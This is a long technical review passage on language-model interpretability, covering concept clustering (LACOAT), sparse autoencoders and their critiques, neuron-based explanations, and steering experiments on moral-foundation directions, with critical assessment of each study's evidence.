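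Yu and colleagues concentrate on the last layer because its clusters fit the predictions best, but these clusters largely match the labels. In 45 of the 400 clusters from RoBERTa's first set of activations, more than 90% of the members came from reviews with the same label. In the last layer, this was true of 380 clusters. A cluster of positive reviews may therefore show little more than that the model classified the review as positive.

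### Human judgements

Yu and colleagues applied LACOAT to four tasks: labelling parts of speech, detecting toxic comments, classifying film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (natural language inference). They used three fine-tuned 12-layer models. For the reviews and toxic comments, they also prompted Llama-2-7b-chat without fine-tuning it.

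Four annotators judged explanations of 50 predictions, 28 of them correct and 22 wrong. By majority vote, they saw a relation between the input and the cluster in 48 cases, and the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44. For the first question, they only had to see some relation, which is easy to find when both texts are film reviews. A random cluster with the same label would have been a useful control.

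ChatGPT's summaries did much worse. Annotators found that the summaries accurately described the cluster in 22 of the 50 cases and helped explain the prediction in 17, only one of which was a wrong prediction. ChatGPT never saw the classifier's activations, so it could only describe similarities between texts. The researchers withheld the predicted label from ChatGPT because, when they included it, ChatGPT explained how the input and cluster supported the label, whether or not it was correct.

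In a second study, annotators rated the usefulness of explanations from LACOAT, integrated gradients and Cockatiel (another concept-based method). They rated LACOAT at least as useful as both other methods for 89% of the examples. That figure includes ties, so LACOAT would have scored 100% if annotators had rated all three methods equally on every example. The annotators also saw explanations from three layers for LACOAT but from only one layer for each of the other methods.

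### Removing the top concept

To test whether the concepts affected predictions, Yu and colleagues averaged the activations in the most important cluster and subtracted this average from the classification token's activation at the last layer. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. The results for RoBERTa were as follows.

| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the top concept | Predictions changed | Changed by a random vector |
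|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Natural language inference | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The top cluster's average contains information that the model uses for the first two tasks, but that information may not be a specific concept. If a review has the activation $(4, 1)$ and its cluster's average is $(3.8, 1.2)$, subtracting the average leaves $(0.2, -0.2)$. This removes nearly all of the activation, including whatever distinguished positive from negative reviews. One would then expect about half of the predictions to change in a task with two labels, and roughly half did. This doesn't explain the small effect on natural language inference, which Yu and colleagues attribute to information being spread over several concepts.

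The random vectors are a weak control. In RoBERTa's 768 dimensions, a random vector has a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any given direction, so subtracting one hardly changes the representation along the direction that separates the labels. Subtracting the average of a different cluster with the same label would have been more informative. If that changed as many predictions, the effect would reflect the label rather than the particular concept.

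### Choosing concepts for their effect

LACOAT forms its clusters first and looks for their effects afterwards. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, instead made a concept's effect on the prediction part of the search. They give the example of a review that calls a film "a hot mess". Because "hot" often occurs with "mess", a method based on correlations might explain the negative verdict by a concept of weather. In their illustration, removing the weather concept leaves the probability of a negative verdict at 90%, while removing a concept of directing lowers it to 60%. They define the impact of a concept $c$ on an input $x$ as

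$$I(c, x) = E[y \mid x,\, c = 0] - E[y \mid x,\, c \text{ unchanged}]$$

where $y$ is the model's output.

The method learns a small number of concept directions (ten in the main experiments), scores an activation along each one, and uses a small network to rebuild the activation from the scores. The rest of the language model then makes its prediction from the rebuilt activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, predictions that match the original ones, and distinct concepts. It also rewards a large change in the prediction when a concept's score is set to zero.

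Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ConceptSHAP, a similar method without the reward for impact. They removed one concept at a time and measured how much this changed the share of the model's predictions that the rebuilt activations reproduced. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters that sorted news articles by topic, the average change was 27.8 percentage points with their method and 2.8 with ConceptSHAP. But ConceptSHAP had reproduced only 17% of the predictions before any concept was removed, so that figure could not fall much. BERT gives a fairer comparison because both methods reproduced more than 93% of its predictions. The changes for BERT were 10.5 points with their method and 4.4 with ConceptSHAP.

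These figures measure nearly the same thing that training rewarded, and they describe predictions from rebuilt activations. More independent evidence comes from a study in which people guessed how the model would classify 100 news articles. Participants were right 72.5% of the time without explanations, 80.5% with highlights and keywords from the high-impact concepts, and 68.5% with highlights and keywords from ConceptSHAP. This test is harder than LACOAT's because participants had to predict the model's classifications, not just rate an explanation.

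The concepts can still be vague. The one with the most impact on BERT's news classifications had "us", "bush", "eu", "new" and "china" among its top words. Such a concept could help someone predict that BERT will label an article as world news, but it doesn't identify a political position.

### Moral and political questions

Of LACOAT's four tasks, toxicity classification is the closest to moral judgement. In one case, RoBERTa labelled a harmless comment with religious and cultural terms as toxic. LACOAT explained the prediction with a cluster full of insults, and ChatGPT described both the comment and the cluster as having a context of religion and culture. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate religion with toxicity. This hypothesis is useful, but the cluster doesn't establish it. One could test it by adding religious words to other harmless comments. The study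 did not cover moral dilemmas, moral foundations or political positions.

Clustering may not work well for these. BERT classified 84% of the inference examples correctly, yet none of its 400 last-layer clusters came mostly from examples with one label. Yu and colleagues speculate that BERT may not have captured the task, but that is hard to reconcile with its accuracy. Its activations probably did contain information about the labels, but this information accounted for too little of the variation between activations to determine the clusters. The same may have happened when Reblitz-Richardson clustered moral sentences.

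Clustering also puts each activation in exactly one group, even though a word can be plural, negative and about acting all at once, and a sentence can be about both care and authority. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) instead models an activation as approximately a weighted sum of contributions from several concepts. Hard boundaries caused practical problems for LACOAT too. On held-out activations from BERT's last layer, its mapping classifier chose the right cluster 84% of the time for parts of speech but only 68% for film reviews. For the reviews, the right cluster was among the classifier's top five choices 94% of the time, so many errors were probably between neighbouring clusters, but a reader sees only one cluster.

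The heavy computation that hierarchical clustering requires is an easier problem to fix. Yu and colleagues say that the method can't easily handle a corpus of a million tokens. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (2024) found that k-means, which needs less computation, produced clusters of similar quality. K-means still assigns each activation to only one of a fixed number of clusters, the one with the nearest centre.

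LACOAT's developers tested the 2024 method mostly on small fine-tuned classifiers. Much of the later work uses learned dictionaries, in which one activation can contain several features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces this approach back to TCAV. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), which also uses sparse autoencoders, includes ConceptSHAP and the high-impact method among its baselines. Researchers still use attribution but now apply it to learned features, for example to find those behind misaligned answers.

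Researchers still use clustering, and they still use language models to describe the clusters. For *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), a language model classified clusters as semantic or syntactic from their top tokens, the predicted next tokens and a few example contexts. The researchers withheld the concept's name, the model's identity and the layer so that the classification could not just repeat what they expected to find.

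## Sparse features and neurons as units of meaning

LACOAT assigns each activation to one cluster, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes it as a sum of several features from a learned dictionary, so the same word can count as both French and legal. SAEs became one of the field's main tools after 2023, but researchers still disagree about whether their features are the concepts a model uses. In late 2026 several argued that the network's own neurons are a better unit of meaning.

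### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number for the strength of each feature:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_j$, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

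Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the 2,304-number activations of Gemma-2-2B, and aimed for 80 to 320 active features per token.

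For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, the dictionary has three features, and all biases are zero. A word in a French contract has the activation $(2.6, 0.8)$.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Encoder score | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 2 |
| French | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1 |
| Poetry | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.92 | 0 |

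The decoder computes $2 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$, which matches the original activation exactly. The encoder weights for the legal-text feature differ from its direction, $(1, 0)$, because that direction overlaps with the French feature's. A plain dot product with $(1, 0)$ would give 2.6 instead of 2, and the extra 0.6 would come from the French feature.

Legal text at strength 3.2 plus poetry at strength 1 also gives exactly $(2.6, 0.8)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.3 for the first answer and 0.42 for this one, so training favours the first. Many newer SAEs have no such penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest strengths (TopK). Both answers use two features, so setting $k = 2$ wouldn't favour either on this activation. The concepts identified with an SAE therefore depend partly on how its designers enforce sparsity.

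A transcoder uses the same two layers as an SAE to approximate the computation of an MLP block. Its encoder reads the activation that enters the block, and its decoder approximates what the block adds to the residual stream. An SAE might show a feature for "Japan" before the block and one for "Tokyo" after it. A transcoder feature connects the two, because its encoder weights show what activates it and its decoder direction shows what it adds. A transcoder has the form of an MLP block, but it is much wider and has few units active at a time.

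### Labels for features

The features come without names, and there are too many to name by hand. Researchers collect the texts on which a feature is strongest and ask a language model what the texts have in common. They often check the label by giving it to a judge model that can't see the activations. In the detection test, the judge picks the texts that should activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens should activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model both to write the labels and to judge them.

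Labels describe a feature's strongest examples best. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which tested a very small model, Pythia-70M, found that scores dropped significantly when the test used only random pieces of text, although the learned features still beat the baselines. Labels can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

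### Features against plain probes

If features correspond to a model's concepts, a probe that reads only a few relevant features should work better on scarce or messy data than a probe that reads the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to raw activations.

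With so many methods and tasks, SAE probes would sometimes win by luck, so the researchers chose a method for each task before looking at the test data. They picked the one with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't help when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. When they flipped some of the training labels, a plain logistic regression did better than an SAE probe.

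Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a small advantage on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain it. Their own SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines also had a sensible way to combine tokens.

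A feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on their French translations. It didn't respond at all to the French phrase for "living room", so it tracked some English words more than the idea. This failure is particularly relevant to moral and political concepts.

These comparisons don't show that the features are unreal, because a probe learns from labels for the exact task, while an SAE learns its features without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give only a mild advantage.

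### Features from random networks

Good labels are limited evidence that SAE features capture something a model has learned, because labels for features from a randomized network can score as well. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and labelled the features as usual. The labels for the random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest models, but in the largest, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

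Even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find an easily labeled feature for that word. When the researchers gave every token a fresh random embedding at each occurrence, the scores fell to near chance. Features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those of the random networks stayed tied to one or a few. The average label score doesn't capture this difference because it measures how easy a feature is to describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures.

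Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known ones. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once, and gave each SAE the right number of features. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (3 out of 3,200 in one case). When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK found 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions. SAEs miss rare concepts most often, and many specific moral or political concepts are presumably rare.

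On real activations, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with partly random versions. They fixed either the encoder weights or the feature directions at their random starting values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from there.

| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
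| Editing the model's facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The SAE whose directions could move a limited distance from their random starts could still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly perpendicular to almost any given direction. But an SAE with fixed random directions can learn only when to use them, and it was also competitive, so these measures can't establish that an SAE's directions are the ones the model uses.

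The dictionary an SAE learns also depends on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B that differed only in these weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. TopK, the best design in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, was less stable than the older design with a sparsity penalty.

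### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides a concept that a smaller one represents with a single feature, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and another for those that start with uppercase "L". Splitting does little harm as long as a researcher finds all the resulting features.

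Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", though the model could spell "short" correctly. A separate feature for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed about as much. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for "S" as the first letter, but had little effect if the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe.

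The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let "starts with S" be the direction $(1, 0)$ and everything else about "short" the direction $(0, 1)$, so the word's activation is $(1, 1)$. An SAE can rebuild it from two features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2, or from a single feature with direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ and strength 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours it whenever one concept always comes with another. Many moral concepts form such hierarchies. For instance, a feature for harm might not activate on poisonings because a feature for poison has absorbed the harm direction.

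Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others. These SAEs were all trained on models with at most about 2 billion parameters, and the tests used a spelling task. Still, the argument that the sparsity penalty encourages absorption doesn't depend on model size.

### Known and unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these tests evaluate them on the wrong tasks. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be less effective when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. It argues that SAEs are powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, such as one that biases a model's decisions.

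In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, for example, one SAE feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the ChatGPT texts in the data ended in a full stop more often. They later exposed the same flaw with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest. An SAE therefore wasn't necessary to find the flaw, although the SAE feature prompted them to look for it.

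The defence is convincing for positive findings, since researchers can check a suggested concept by other means and discard it if the label was wrong. It doesn't support negative findings, because absorption and the large variation between random starts can leave a dictionary without a feature for fairness or for a political party. Such a gap is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

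### The return to neurons

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed hard to interpret. Many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, though *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out others, such as a network giving its concepts perpendicular directions that don't line up with neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples of both superposition and single-meaning neurons in language models.

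In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped make the original case for superposition, argued that the field had misread the evidence for it. He returned to InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early work, in which almost no last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. In a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under superposition, one would expect unrelated concepts to share a neuron.

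Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each sign of a neuron's activation, or pole, separately. He found that about 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related ones, but he did not yet understand 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools, newer models and a broader idea of what counts as one job may each explain part of the difference. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one job that has branched out, but others could reasonably count two. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

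By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image model even older than InceptionV1, the directions along which activations varied most were a better basis than neurons. If Cammarata is right about old architectures, this may be weak evidence about current language models.

Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues tested neurons by their effects, without asking what they mean, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". About 200 neurons were enough to control the verb form almost completely, which is similar to the number of SAE features required. Previous studies had often examined an MLP block's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons. Measuring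 the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. But grammar tests built from templates are an easy case, and moral judgements may involve far more neurons.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published Goodfire's more technical case, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. When they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations at each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else entirely. A better test would use passages on the same topic that don't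 activate the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is more impressive.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models and found a less encouraging trend. Within each family of ordinary (dense) models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to explain one word. This doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, because keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact takes many more neurons than making one verb agree. The practical hope for neurons therefore depends on narrow questions having small answers. inneratom-ai has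 not yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most studies read a neuron from its inputs. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes the procedure: show the model many texts that contain a concept, such as a for loop in computer code, and record how strongly each neuron responds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. An MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons,

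$$m(h) = \sum_j a_j(h)\, w_j$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ is a fixed list of numbers, one column of the block's second matrix. The activation changes with the text, but $w_j$ never does. However varied the inputs that excite a neuron, it can only add more or less of the same vector, or subtract it.

Subtraction matters because newer models such as Llama compute the activation as a product of two scores:

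$$a_j(h) = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot h)\,(u_j \cdot h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(s) = \frac{s}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The first factor works as a gate. If the gate score $g_j \cdot h$ is 3 and the other score is −2, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts a large multiple of $w_j$. If the gate score is −3 instead, the activation is only about 0.3 and the neuron adds a small multiple of $w_j$. A neuron can therefore write in the direction of either $w_j$ or $-w_j$, which is why Cammarata counts poles.

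Shone and Dunlap's main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active in a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates leaves out what the two questions have in common. But it has a single effect on the output, which is to make "John" more likely.

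A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when it was moved to most other layers. If this holds up, researchers can compare neurons from different layers without a separate dictionary for each layer.

The figure is low partly because it measures what neurons do to the model's output, not what activates them. The "John" neuron still responds to unrelated topics, so the older objection holds for detection: someone using the neuron to find religious content would get false alarms from text about password crackers. The effect on output is more relevant to attribution, which is about what pushed the model towards an answer. The figure also relies on Anthropic's J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts in a model's internal layers, and both researchers did the work at Anthropic. If a neuron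 had a second concept that the lens can't put into words, it would presumably go uncounted.

### Facts spread over readable neurons

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates how a model might complete "Michael Jordan plays". At the word "Jordan", the activation contains both names. An MLP block combines them and adds what the model has stored about the person, including basketball. An attention head then carries this information to the last word. The illustration assumes one neuron per feature, in which case switching off a single neuron could erase the fact.

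Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which stand for concepts related to the fact. For Michael Jordan, one might expect some neurons to write "basketball" and others to write "athlete" or "Chicago", so the model could still reach the answer after losing one of them. Researchers can therefore read a fact that is spread across many neurons if they look at the neurons as a group, though earlier researchers had seen this spread as a reason to give up on neurons.

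*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons in a comparison much like the one in which SAE features did worse. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, without training a detector on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

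## Steering experiments on moral concepts

A probe can show that a concept is readable from a model's activations, but not that later layers respond to it. Steering tests this by changing the activation. Researchers choose a layer, let the model compute its activation $h$ there, and replace it with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a concept direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The remaining layers then run on $h'$ as usual. If a push along a loyalty direction makes a model rate loyalty as more important, and a push the other way makes it rate loyalty as less important, then something downstream depends on that direction.

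Steering shows what effect a direction can have, which may differ from its effect in an ordinary answer. Strong enough steering could change a verdict that the model normally reaches without using that direction. To find out what an ordinary answer depended on, researchers have to remove a direction or feature and see whether the answer changes, as Tiwari and colleagues did with features for truth.

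### Directions from short scenarios

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* applied steering to five moral foundations (all but liberty) in 14 models. These were the base and instruct versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers began with scenarios that psychologists had written for Moral Foundations Theory. In one, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play, which violates the care foundation. GPT-5-mini wrote more in the same style, bringing the total to over 200 for each foundation and over 200 that broke only a social convention. In a survey of 39 people, the original moral scenarios scored 3.45 out of 5 for wrongness and the new ones 3.31.

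Each foundation's direction at a given layer is the difference between the mean last-token activation for its scenarios and the mean for breaches of convention. Breaches of convention are a better contrast than neutral sentences because they also describe someone breaking a rule. The moral scenarios also showed no shared negative tone on a word-based sentiment score. But moral violations are presumably more serious than breaches of convention, and the study doesn't report matching the two sets for seriousness, so the directions could partly reflect seriousness.

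### Separation on Reddit posts

To test the directions on ordinary writing, the researchers scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the scores of a foundation's posts were from those of the comparison posts. This is the average distance one would have to move the scores of one group to reproduce the distribution of the other. They divided it by the pooled standard deviation within the groups. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the result is $d'$, the gap between the two averages measured in standard deviations.

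Across the seven base models and five foundations, the distance ranged from 0.16 (an AUROC of about 0.55) to 0.71 (about 0.69). Authority was usually the easiest foundation to detect, with a median AUROC of 0.61, and loyalty the hardest, with 0.56.

Reddit posts are a much harder test than matched sentences, so such figures don't show that the models lack the concepts, but they do make it hard to accept the paper's description of the directions as "highly separable". The figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer for each model and foundation using the same posts that they used for the reported result. They picked the layer with the largest distance among those where the foundation's posts scored higher than the comparison posts. Even a random direction would reach some positive distance at its best layer, and the researchers don't report how large that distance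 would be.

Like any comparison with a non-moral baseline, this one also can't show that a model distinguishes the five foundations from one another.

### Whether the human groups appear

The paper's appendix addresses this by contrasting the foundations in pairs. A direction built from care scenarios minus loyalty scenarios will reflect whatever differs between the two sets, so its existence isn't a finding. Testing whether it also separates new texts is more informative.

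Loyalty and authority were barely distinguishable in all 14 models. Even at the best layer, the distance between them was only 0.06 to 0.27, which corresponds to AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58. Sanctity was far from the other moral foundations in 12 models. In the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the distance from authority was 0.82 for sanctity but only 0.07 for loyalty. Fairness was closer to authority than to care, also in 12 models.

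Moral Foundations Theory groups care with fairness, and sanctity with loyalty and authority. In most of the models, care and sanctity were instead each separate, and fairness, loyalty and authority were close together. This agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's probe geometry, where the theory's two groups were also absent and care had the least in common with the other foundations. The agreement is more informative because the studies used different models, texts and methods. It doesn't show that the models differ from people in general, because the two groups are also absent in some cultures, according to research cited in the appendix.

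The figures in the paper's appendix support about three clusters, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that models separate morality into "multiple, irreducible" dimensions. The clusters are still some evidence against a single moral axis, although posts about sanctity may simply cover different subjects from the rest.

### Base and instruct versions

All seven base models showed some separation, so the directions don't depend on post-training. The effect of post-training varied by model family. The distance for care rose by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the distance for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, all five distances fell, by 0.09 to 0.34. The distances in Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed.

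The researchers compared the two versions at the layer where the base model had done best. This favours the base model, because its result at that layer will be partly luck, so some of the decline in Qwen could come from the choice of layer. The increases in Llama and Mistral are more convincing because they appeared despite this bias.

Post-training also made the Llama directions more consistent. Averaged over the foundations, moral posts scored lower than the comparison posts at 33% of layers in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and at 4% in the instruct version. A random direction would give about 50%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure fell from 25% in the base version to 3% in the instruct version.

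### Features inside the foundations

The researchers also had sparse autoencoders for four of the models. At every fourth layer, they selected the ten features whose directions were most similar to each foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 then labelled each feature and assigned it to a foundation only if the web texts that most strongly activated it supported the assignment. Five reviewers checked the assignments and corrected about 8% of them.

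Some features fit the moral concept they were assigned to. One care feature in Llama responds to graphic accounts of suffering, and one in Qwen to condemnations of bullying. Others have little to do with morality, such as an authority feature for job titles containing "assistant" and a care feature for low-calorie food. The paper's text describes one Llama feature as tracking emotional distress, but its table lists the same feature under authority, as one for organisational management. No feature was confidently assigned to loyalty, which the researchers attribute to their limited sample of 50,000 documents. These features are better evidence of which topics lie near each direction than of what makes up a moral concept.

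### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

The steering experiments used a questionnaire that measures how much people care about each moral foundation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers scored each question by averaging the five numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than having the model write an answer. For example, probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 20% for 1 through 5 give a score of 3.5.

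The same $\alpha$ can be a nudge in one model and a violent shove in another, because activations differ in size. The researchers therefore expressed the strength of the push as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer:

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha}{\bar r}$$

If activations have an average length of 50, $\rho = 0.1$ means adding a vector of length 5. The experiments used seven values of $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0.2 and fitted a straight line to the change in score. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the line for the best layer had a positive slope and explained at least 90% of the variation.

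The test is easy to pass, so 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it seems. Over a short enough range, almost any smooth response looks like a straight line, whatever the steering direction. A random direction would push the score the right way at roughly half of the layers, and the researchers searched every layer for one that met their criteria. The paper reports no random-direction control for steering, and without one, the result provides little evidence that these directions are specifically moral.

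The sizes of the slopes are more informative. The paper gives a slope of 1.42 for the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the strongest push moves a score by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale. For the base version of Mistral 7B, the slope is 0.13 and the shift is under 0.03 points. Even a shift this small can count as a success if the line is straight. Post-training made the Llama 8B and Mistral models easier to steer, but it reduced the slopes in the Qwen models by a factor of about two to four.

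The paper also reports only how each direction affected its own foundation's score, so a direction that made a model choose higher numbers for everything would appear to work for all five foundations. The researchers corrected for this response style in a second questionnaire but not in the main one.

Both failures came from the instruct version of Qwen3-30B. Without steering, this model scored 26% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, which is close to guessing. Reading answers directly from its probabilities evidently doesn't work, perhaps because it normally reasons before answering. Its questionnaire scores may be unreliable too.

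In 20 combinations from the four models with autoencoders, the researchers also steered the models along the sum of the ten features, scaled to length 1. The slope was steeper than with the full direction in 17 of them, possibly because the features leave out incidental differences between the scenarios. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the full direction hardly moved authority or loyalty, but the features moved both. The researchers suggest that subtracting the breaches of convention had removed part of the signal, which is plausible because disobedience and bad manners are similar.

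The features may also disturb the model more than the full direction does. At $\rho = -0.2$, they lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's MMLU score by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the full direction. The other three models lost at most 1.3 points, so this can't explain the result in every model. Since the researchers selected the features for their similarity to the full direction, the result doesn't independently confirm that they found the right direction.

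### Effects on other values

A better test is whether steering changes answers that have no obvious connection to the original scenarios. The researchers steered the models along the difference between care and authority, then gave them a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Steering towards care should raise scores for universalism and benevolence and lower scores for tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two broader scores, the shifts had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases (76%). The 84 cases are not independent tests, because one of the broader scores is the average of universalism and benevolence. Shifts as small as 0.001 per unit of $\rho$ also counted as correct.

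The researchers also asked each model to place itself on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. They write in the main text that steering shifted political ideology as moral psychology predicts. In the appendix results, however, steering towards care made four models more liberal, left four essentially unchanged and made six more conservative. The researchers point out that a single question is a noisy measure and that post-training may suppress political self-description. The second explanation doesn't apply to the base models, which have had no post-training, and four of them moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

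### Why a readable direction may steer badly

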